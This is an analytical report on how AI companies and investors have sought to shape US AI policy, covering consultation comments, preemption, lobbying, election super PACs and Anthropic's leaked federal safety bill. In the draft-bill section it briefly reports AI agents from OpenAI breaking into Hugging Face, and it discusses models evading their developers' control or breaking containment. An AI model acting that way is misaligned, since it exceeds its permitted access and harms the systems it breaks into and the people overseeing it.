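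The researchers collected 40 federal consultations on AI, run by 10 agencies, that had led to a government response such as a report or guidance. The consultations had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, near-identical letters from organised campaigns, and files they could not analyse, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against 101 comments marked by hand.

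Long comments usually cite more, so the researchers compared comments of equal length. They also allowed for differences between consultations and for organisations that commented repeatedly. Their model predicts about four citations in a business comment of typical length. The last column below is that figure multiplied by each group's ratio.

| Who commented | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length | Expected citations at typical length |
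|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 times | 9.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 0.62 times | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. If companies were using comments to overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, one would expect them to cite more research than universities. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture. They also point out that some of the companies calling for "evidence-based policymaking" cite less evidence than almost all other commenters.

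The researchers expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did, but found no reliable difference. Just over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, and the top 5 percent (38 commenters) made 54.8 percent of all self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions.

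The paper claims at one point that businesses cite their own research most often, but its figures contradict this. About 16 percent of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40 percent for universities. Businesses stood out because 64 percent of their self-cited research had not yet passed peer review, although this figure is based on only 117 citations.

The study is good evidence about how densely businesses cite sources, but weaker evidence about frontier developers. "Business" covers every kind of company, so OpenAI and Google account for a tiny part of its 709 comments. Trade associations are a separate category, even though they often speak for the same companies, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. For example, the AI Progress response cites four court decisions on fair use, an issue that Anthropic's own submission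 leaves out.

Comparing comments of equal length also leaves out part of what worried Wagner, since a company's 60-page comment may overwhelm an official with detail even if each page has few footnotes. The two-page minimum excluded 10,452 comments, at least 8,327 of them from individuals, so the study provides little evidence about how ordinary people take part.

Citing many kinds of source does not make a group impartial, because an advocacy group can cite forty varied sources that all support one policy. Tran and colleagues nonetheless call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning people who widen the range of options before a decision-maker, because these groups drew on many kinds of source. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record what each comment recommended or whether regulators acted on it.

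### Whether comments change rules

Early studies of older areas of regulation found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence through comments. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, with more data, found that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses affect the final rules more than others do. In a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

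A more recent study by Alexander Love covers 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. According to Tran and colleagues, it found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments in order to reject them, particularly comments from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to protect a rule in court, because a judge may strike it down if officials ignored a serious objection. A regulator's mention of a comment is therefore poor evidence that the comment had influence. In the other third, the text did change, but the agency may have had other reasons for changing it.

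These findings apply only loosely to the Action Plan, which isn't a binding rule. An agency that writes a rule normally publishes a proposal, must consider the comments and then explains its decision, so researchers can compare the proposal with the final rule. The White House had no such duty when it wrote the plan, and there was no earlier version to compare with the plan.

### From a request for preemption to an executive order

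Preemption is the easiest of the developers' requests to trace after March 2025, because it soon reached Congress. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected to the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors later did the same. Amodei of Anthropic also opposed it, calling a ten-year ban too blunt. Senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and then negotiated a five-year version, but the deal fell through. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

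The Action Plan came out three weeks later with the milder approach of steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. In the autumn, House leaders tried and failed to put preemption into the annual defence bill. Trump signed an executive order on 11 December that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband money from the states concerned, and it called for a proposal to Congress for a single national framework.

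The order did not give the developers what they had requested, because a president cannot cancel a state law by decree. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress". Without such an act, the federal government would have to persuade judges that particular state laws were invalid. The dispute continued in the federal bills of 2026.

Public criticism probably affected the order too. After a draft leaked in November, critics warned that it threatened state laws protecting children. The signed version specified that the proposal to Congress should not override child safety laws.

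Three developers asked for preemption in March, the House voted for a moratorium in May and the president acted in December. That sequence is compatible with industry influence, but also with several other explanations. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had proposed a moratorium on AI regulation in 2024, before the consultation. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills in early 2025, and these could have alarmed companies and Republican lawmakers independently. Investors and business associations also wanted preemption.

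The moratorium also differed from what the developers had requested in writing. OpenAI and Google had asked for relief from state laws on frontier models, but the House bill covered many kinds of automated decision systems, including software that screens tenants or job applicants. The bill did not create the federal partnership that OpenAI had offered in exchange for relief.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the submissions show that these companies wanted the policy to move in this direction, but not that they caused it to. Developers and their investors were also pressing for preemption through lobbying and election spending, so even if industry did persuade Congress or the White House, its written comments may have contributed little.

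## Lobbying and election spending in the United States

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report every three months how much they spent and which subjects they raised. According to PowerMap (2026), an anonymous website, OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic spent $720,000 in 2024. Anthropic now spends more than twice that in a single quarter, and OpenAI's spending in the third quarter of 2026 was close to its 2024 total.

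| Federal lobbying, $ million | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 2.1 in the first nine months | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | under 2 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Google | 13.1 | 2.9 | 3.57 | usually over 3 |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | at least 2 | 2.69 | at least 2 |
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |

The 2025 totals for the four larger companies come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and Anthropic's comes from Quartz (2026). Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) covers the first quarter of 2026. The second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*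 (2026) gives the third-quarter figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) gives Meta's. The approximate entries are based on UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $9.4 million on lobbying, about half of the $19 million Meta spent. But Meta also lobbies on subjects such as online child safety and privacy, so only part of its total went to AI policy.

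*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put the third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the figures in the table add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia follows a tax-law definition of lobbying and the other two follow the lobbying statute. Those different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they can't explain why two sums of the same reports differ.

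A better explanation is that the higher counts probably add the separate reports that outside lobbying firms file for the same clients. A company's own total normally includes what it pays those firms, so adding both would count some money twice. Nvidia's figures suggest this has happened. Infobae puts the company's spending at $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026, while Nvidia's own reports for the second and third quarters total $3.4 million. That would leave $2.64 million for the first quarter, but Nvidia had never spent more than $2 million in a quarter before the third quarter of 2026.

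### What the reports leave out

In its third-quarter lobbying disclosure, Anthropic listed export controls in the AI Overwatch Act and the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act. OpenAI listed oversight of AI safety, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with one another. Companies don't have to state their positions in these disclosures. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that the entries don't show whether a company supports or opposes a provision, and that the amount spent doesn't show whether the lobbying succeeded.

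Federal reports also exclude lobbying in state capitals, where developers fought over the California and New York bills. Trade associations file under their own names. A chief executive who occasionally meets a senator usually doesn't have to register as a lobbyist.

Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for the six companies in the table in early 2026, including 88 for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Thirty of the 307 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

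### The trip to Austin

AI developers sometimes meet congressional aides on trips that other organisations pay for. In May 2026 the ITI Institute, a nonprofit whose parent is a technology trade association, flew a dozen aides to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the aides met executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The group included senior counsels on the House subcommittee that oversees AI, and the legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' group on AI.

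Four days after the aides returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft bill. It would have required outside safety audits of large developers twice a year and stopped states from passing new AI rules for three years. The trade association praised the draft and said it looked forward to working on "preemptive federal AI legislation".

The idea for the bill can't have come from the trip, despite the bad timing, because nobody writes 269 pages in four days. The compulsory audits also went against the association's lobbying for voluntary standards. A more realistic worry is that the trip influenced the advice the same aides later gave their employers on the draft. They had just spent three days hearing the case for preemption from companies that wanted it, and Shaw's report mentions no comparable trip to meet the state officials who would lose their powers.

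### Two election networks

Investors and executives also try to influence AI policy through elections. In August 2025, they launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

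Public First, a rival network that campaigns for stronger safeguards, followed a few months later. Anthropic gave at least $20 million to a nonprofit associated with Public First, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Moore (2026) reported in *AI Boom on K Street* that Meta set up its own super PACs and planned to spend $65 million through them.

Public First's spending shows that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, was wrong when he told POGO in October 2026 that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

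Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a spokesman, Josh Vlasto. Fairshake spends heavily against a few candidates who favour regulation and supports friendly ones in both parties. According to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, Leading the Future divides this work between two super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, sends candidates a questionnaire about AI policy. Public First also has one arm for each party.

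Most of the advertisements never mentioned AI. One from Public First's side told Utah Republicans that President Trump trusted Representative Celeste Maloy, and another advertisement praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies, according to the Los Angeles Times. Voters who saw them were unlikely to learn that the sponsors cared about AI law, let alone what they wanted from it.

### How donors stay anonymous

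Super PACs must name their donors in public reports. Many politically active nonprofits don't have to, even though they can spend money on elections and give to super PACs. If a technology investor gives money to a nonprofit, which then gives some of it to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists the nonprofit but not the investor. Critics call money from undisclosed donors dark money. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks campaign finance, counted more than $1 billion of it in the 2024 elections.

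Both AI networks include nonprofits. In June 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that Public First's network had received millions of dollars from undisclosed donors, in addition to Anthropic's money. The secrecy is awkward for a group that wants AI companies to disclose more. Leading the Future's largest gifts went to its super PAC, so the public knows more about who funded it.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) reported that Anthropic barred the nonprofit Public First from spending its gift on elections. Even with this restriction, the gift could free up other donors' money for elections. If a nonprofit has $10 million from other donors and needs $8 million for salaries and research, it can spend only $2 million on elections. If a restricted gift covers the salaries and research, it can spend the whole $10 million on elections. Nobody has published accounts that show whether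 Public First moved money in this way.

### The New York primary

The two networks mostly avoided each other's races. The exception was the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 for a House seat in Manhattan, in which Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran. Leading the Future had made him its first target the previous autumn.

The group's advertisements attacked Bores's character more than his law. The group told voters that a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud, had spent $100,000 to support Bores in 2022. Although its funders wanted fewer AI rules, the group presented Bores as the wrong person to protect children from AI, asking in one advertisement, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?"

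Public First's advertisements were more direct, describing Bores as a computer engineer who had seen how dangerous unregulated AI could be and had written a law to hold technology companies accountable. A smaller super PAC, Dream NYC, spent another $1.7 million to support him. Its two largest donors work on AI safety, one at Anthropic and the other at OpenAI.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly. NDTV Profit puts Leading the Future's spending against Bores at $8 million and Public First's spending for him at $15 million. Two other figures need explaining:

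- Two days before the vote, the Los Angeles Times reported that each side had spent more than $7.5 million. Late spending may account for some of the difference on Public First's side, but it would have had to double its total in two days, so the newspaper probably counted fewer of its committees.
- Sledge's count from federal records is $21.3 million for both networks together, while the final figures add up to about $23 million. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.1 million from Sledge's total leaves $13.2 million for Public First. Adding Dream NYC's $1.7 million brings that to $14.9 million, so the $15 million figure may include Dream NYC.

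By any of these counts, the losing side spent at least as much as the winning side. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected regulation. It also doesn't show that the attacks caused Bores's defeat, since he faced several well-known candidates, including a grandson of President Kennedy.

The campaign against him may have helped weaken the RAISE Act long before the election. Think Big spent its first $118,350 on advertisements in late 2025. Shortly afterwards, Transformer reported that Governor Hochul was considering weakening the act, and she signed a weaker version in December. But trade associations had been asking her for a veto since the summer, and the White House was preparing its order against state AI laws, so the advertisements were at most one source of pressure among several.

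### The November results

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it supported won, according to NDTV Profit. Two of its races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published these figures. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Its winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law.

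Published totals for the AI groups range widely because they cover different things.

| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge | Both networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |
| Tech Influence Watch, a tracker cited by Stan | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | $79 million |
| NDTV Profit | Both networks, with Public First's own figure | At least $117 million |

Some of the gap between the last two totals comes from races outside Congress, such as the race for governor of Florida, on which Leading the Future spent over $2 million. Public First's own figure may also include work by its nonprofit that doesn't appear in super PAC reports. For comparison, Fairshake spent $166 million and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

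### Why win rates do not measure influence

Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races and Public First won 59 percent. These percentages mainly reflect which candidates each network chose. A group that gave $10,000 to each of 40 incumbents in safe seats could expect to win nearly all 40 races without changing any result. Leading the Future spent much of its general election money on safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

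A better measure would include only close races. White's *Election results* separates competitive seats from those with a likely winner. Even in close races, the national mood can hide the effect of the money. Stan cites a count by Fortune in which most Republicans in the closest races lost, whichever AI network supported them. In South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, the Senate candidate Darline Graham lost even though Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on her. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". If voters were turning against Republicans and data centres that year, a network's candidate could lose even if its advertisements had gained votes, or win even if they had no effect.

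Election spending can also influence lawmakers it doesn't target. A state legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores might decide not to introduce an AI bill, and that decision would not show up in election results. But Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expected members of Congress to fear angry voters more than AI money, according to a report on NDTV Profit. Both effects are plausible, and telling which is stronger will require counting the AI bills that lawmakers introduce and support over the next few years.

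Winning candidates don't always do what their supporters hoped. Byron Donalds won the race for governor of Florida with Leading the Future's help and then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's largest beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails". Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, was closer to the network's position when he stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness", though he may have believed that anyway.

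Leading the Future also has an easier task if it only wants to prevent new rules. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a minority of friendly senators can block a bill. The network loses that advantage when it asks for preemption, which also needs 60 votes.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic said about the money

Three weeks before the New York primary, OpenAI tried to distance itself from Leading the Future in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said it had not donated to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded political committee. It described the Brockmans' gifts as personal. It said it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations", and added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

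OpenAI says that it has itself given nothing to super PACs, and no public record contradicts this. But Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) names OpenAI among the developers and individuals who together gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups. Either the center counts executives' gifts as the company's, or OpenAI gave to a nonprofit, a kind of gift its denial doesn't mention.

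The claim of separation is weaker. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI's global policy chief was involved in conceiving Leading the Future. OpenAI may still have had no control over the network later, but the statement omits this involvement, which matters more to the question of independence than where the money came from. The network's main goal, preemption, is also close to what OpenAI requested from the White House in March 2025.

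OpenAI also wrote that groups should "be honest about whom they represent" and promised to make its own case "in our own name". Yet it funded the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, whose name suggests a group of parents. A company can legitimately fund a coalition if the people asked to join or listen to it know who is paying. Someone who saw only the name would not know, so by OpenAI's own standard the coalition should have named its funder in everything it sent to parents and legislators.

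Anthropic was more open about its gift. It argued that large sums were already going to groups that opposed AI safeguards, and that people who wanted safeguards needed organised support too. The first claim was true, since Leading the Future had started earlier with around $100 million. But Public First went on to outspend that group, both in Bores's race and, by Public First's own count, in the elections as a whole, so Anthropic's argument about unequal funding was weaker by November. Anthropic's policy chief had also criticised the RAISE Act in 2025, so the company's position on the bill was less simple than Public First's advertisements suggested.

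Public attention changed what some donors were willing to fund. After the Bores race, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future amid strong objections from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, distanced himself from the group in October and said through a spokesman that he would not give again. OpenAI's employees could object because they knew about Brockman's first gift, and they would not have known about an anonymous gift to a nonprofit.

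## Anthropic's private draft of a federal safety bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper, the Advanced AI Framework, setting out what it wanted from federal AI law. It then turned the paper into a bill and shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices. The public saw the bill only because Politico obtained the text and published it on 16 October. Anyone can now compare what Anthropic recommended in public with the wording it offered to legislators.

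### From the framework to the leak

In the framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the largest developers test their models for four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would publish the results, hire outside evaluators and answer to a government agency. Anthropic listed several options for stopping a dangerous model but did not choose one. It wrote that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework.

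That same month the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The department cited undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. It therefore had recent experience of the government's power to halt a model when it wrote a bill limiting that power.

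Public concern about AI safety grew over the summer, particularly after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Anthropic was still offering its draft to lawmakers that month, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

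Anthropic confirmed the draft on the day Politico published it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. A spokesperson said the draft represented the framework's proposals. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave a longer reply on 18 October, which Mowshowitz reproduced on his blog. Cimino said policymakers had wanted to see what the framework would look like as a bill.

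### How the draft would work

Published accounts leave some doubt about which companies the draft would cover. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), gives only the framework's thresholds, which cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. According to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, former White House AI adviser David Sacks complained that the draft's lower threshold for frontier models could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would be a tenth of California's, but few start-ups would meet the framework's revenue or spending test.

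Covered developers would have to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. They would also have to undergo periodic reviews by independent evaluators registered with the department. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

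To halt a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

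The draft would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That would displace most of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Laws on child safety and civil rights would remain in force.

Suppose a developer sells a model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and users have found a way around its safeguards. An evaluator that the developer chose and pays finishes its review on a Monday and concludes that the risk is imminent. The evaluator has until Thursday to tell the Commerce Department. The department's lawyers then have to petition a federal judge to suspend the model.

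The department must make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge decides every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and must consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Until a judge acts, the model stays on sale unless the developer withdraws it. California could not ask its own courts to suspend the model in the meantime.

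If the same model helped criminals steal $3 billion through ordinary fraud, the department could not use this power, because fraud is not one of the three listed causes.

### What the framework had disclosed

| Subject | Public framework, June | Private draft, as reported in October |
|---|---|---|
| Size of risk | California's definition of catastrophic risk | The same figures, as the test for halting a model |
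| Types of risk | Four, including automated AI research | Three as grounds for halting a model |
| Grounds for blocking | Missing reports, an inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who can block | An agency, acting directly or only through a court | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Other federal agencies | No provision | May not suspend a model |
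| Evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; licensing, ratings and random assignment as possible safeguards | Register and certify themselves; developers may pay them |
| Urgent findings by evaluators | No deadline | Report within 72 hours |
| Internal use of a model | Developers assess the risk | A court can halt it |
| State laws | Override only if federal law matches the framework | Override on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports; states may not suspend models over catastrophic risk |
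| Updating the rules | Annual review, with a possible role for agency rulemaking | Almost no rulemaking |

A careful reader of the framework could have predicted much of the draft. Anthropic had already listed court enforcement as an option, adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk in a footnote, and said which state rules a strong federal law might replace. The duties to test models and publish the results were also public.

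The leak revealed the bar on other federal agencies, the limit on state suspensions, the instructions to the judge and the 72-hour deadline. It also showed that Anthropic had left out most of its suggestions for keeping evaluators honest. In June, the company had warned that developers might shop for the most lenient evaluator and suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign them at random.

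Some of what came to light made the bill stronger. Cimino pointed out that under the draft, a court could halt a lab's internal use of a dangerous model, and developers would have to report a model that broke out of containment and reached outside systems. He said Anthropic had made these changes after the summer's incidents.

The change in the grounds for blocking may matter most. Under one of the framework's options, a developer that gave its evaluator too little time or access could lose the right to release further models until it corrected the problem. An agency can fairly easily show that an evaluator had too little time or access. Under the draft, the government would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, which is much harder if the evaluator could not examine the model properly. Anthropic had presented the earlier rule only as an option, so it did not break a promise by dropping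 it. But its spokesperson said the bill "represents" the framework's proposals without indicating how much the company had narrowed them.

### The objections and Cimino's answers

Critics objected first to how much harm a model had to threaten before the government could block it. Mother Jones wrote that the government could not regulate a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. That is overstated. The government could not use the bill to block such a model, but the developer would still have to test it and publish the results. Cimino answered that the harm thresholds came directly from California law and did not protect companies from liability. He added that it was probably time to reconsider them.

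The figures come from SB 53, which uses them to define the risks a company must write a plan for and gives the state no power to halt a model. They become a much higher barrier when they are the minimum for an emergency order and the danger must also be imminent. The main rival bill in the House, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), shares this weakness. It uses the same two figures, although it covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones.

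Mowshowitz argued that the Hugging Face break-in would not have triggered anything under the draft, because it killed nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. He is probably right that it would not have triggered blocking, but the new duty to report a model that breaks containment seems written for that kind of incident.

The burden of proof drew the angriest response among the comments that Mowshowitz collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the nonprofit that OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, said the Commerce Department would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. He also objected that the draft required the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of not blocking it. He argued that these rules, combined with the limits on states, would probably make it harder to stop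 a model than it is under existing law.

Cimino replied that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, and he compared it to existing emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. He accepted that the bar for using it couldn't be so high that nobody ever did. Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, and he thought the government should be able to suspend a model first and argue in court afterwards.

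Calvin's point about the one-sided instruction is a little weaker than it looks. A judge would consider the harm to the developer only when the government was alleging an imminent catastrophe, so the danger of delay would almost certainly come up anyway. But a judge who doubted the government's evidence could rely on that instruction to refuse an order, and Anthropic could easily have added a sentence about the danger of delay.

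Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, warned that unless the government licensed evaluators, they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic may choose a demanding evaluator, but the bill would also apply to companies that didn't want one. Cimino said Anthropic was still considering how to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators and would soon propose requirements for evaluators. Anthropic had already published remedies for this problem, and it is hard to see why it left them out of the draft.

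On preemption, Cimino said the trade should produce a national policy that was generally stronger and broader than individual state laws. He said the draft preserved state whistleblower laws and liability under common law, which judges develop through their decisions. He promised to rewrite the preemption language, which he called "not precise enough", so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.

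Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft failed Anthropic's own test because it was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws. The framework was also weaker than New York law on reporting safety incidents, allowing developers 15 days instead of 72 hours. Congress could therefore have met Anthropic's condition for preemption by enacting the framework word for word, and still weakened the reporting rule that applies in New York.

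Cimino's statement also left unclear whether the government could still use its other powers to suspend a model. He said the court procedure did not replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls. Yet by Politico's account, the draft explicitly barred every other agency and official from suspending a model. If a national security agency tried to repeat something like the June order, the company and the government could each cite Anthropic's words in support.

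### Bullock's more favourable view

Bullock was kinder to Anthropic than most critics were. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave the company some credit because no other frontier lab had done as much. He liked the draft's provisions for employing auditors continuously and giving them access to information, but thought the access rules might violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

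But he considered the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two main ways. It gave the Commerce Department almost no authority to write detailed rules, and its emergency power to halt a model was narrower. Bullock said someone who took safety seriously might still want both limits, because those are the powers that a president hostile to a particular AI company could most easily abuse.

That concern was reasonable after the June order. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) agreed that a capricious executive branch had targeted Anthropic, but took the draft as a sign that the company was now mainly protecting itself. Both explanations fit the draft, because a court hearing protects any developer from arbitrary orders, including a developer whose model is dangerous.

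Fear of abuse explains the limits on federal officials better than it explains the weak rules for evaluators. A licensing scheme could give officials some leverage over evaluators, but randomly assigning evaluators from a published list would leave officials little room to punish one company. Fear of abuse also does not explain why states should lose the power to suspend a model, unless Anthropic expected state officials to abuse that power too. Hashim added that with state laws overridden and no federal rulemaking, only a new act of Congress could strengthen the regime.

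### The other federal bills of 2026

Anthropic wrote its draft while Congress was already negotiating over a public one, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released on 4 June. The public draft would have overridden state rules on the development of AI models for three years but left states free to regulate how people use them. Large developers that broke its safety rules could have owed up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

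The sponsors published that draft for comment. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade associations among the draft's supporters. It lists the labour federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen among the critics of the draft's preemption clause. Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic group on AI said the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue. Lieu's legislative director had been on the industry-funded trip to Austin a week earlier, but the trip evidently did not win Lieu over.

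After seven weeks of feedback, the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause and moved the safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Public Knowledge, an earlier critic, then backed the bill, according to a statement from Trahan's office that Capitol Releases republished. The act would license independent organisations to assess developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in an emergency. The other parts of the June draft became separate bills, and eleven cleared a House committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

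On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let stronger state laws remain in force. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. By early December there were two more proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares with Trahan's. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

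| Proposal | Who checks the models | Who can stop one | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators that developers may pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Overridden on frontier safety |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed independent organisations | The commerce secretary | No new state duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reports |
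| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The government | Survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government, by refusing approval | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | The commerce secretary | Survive |

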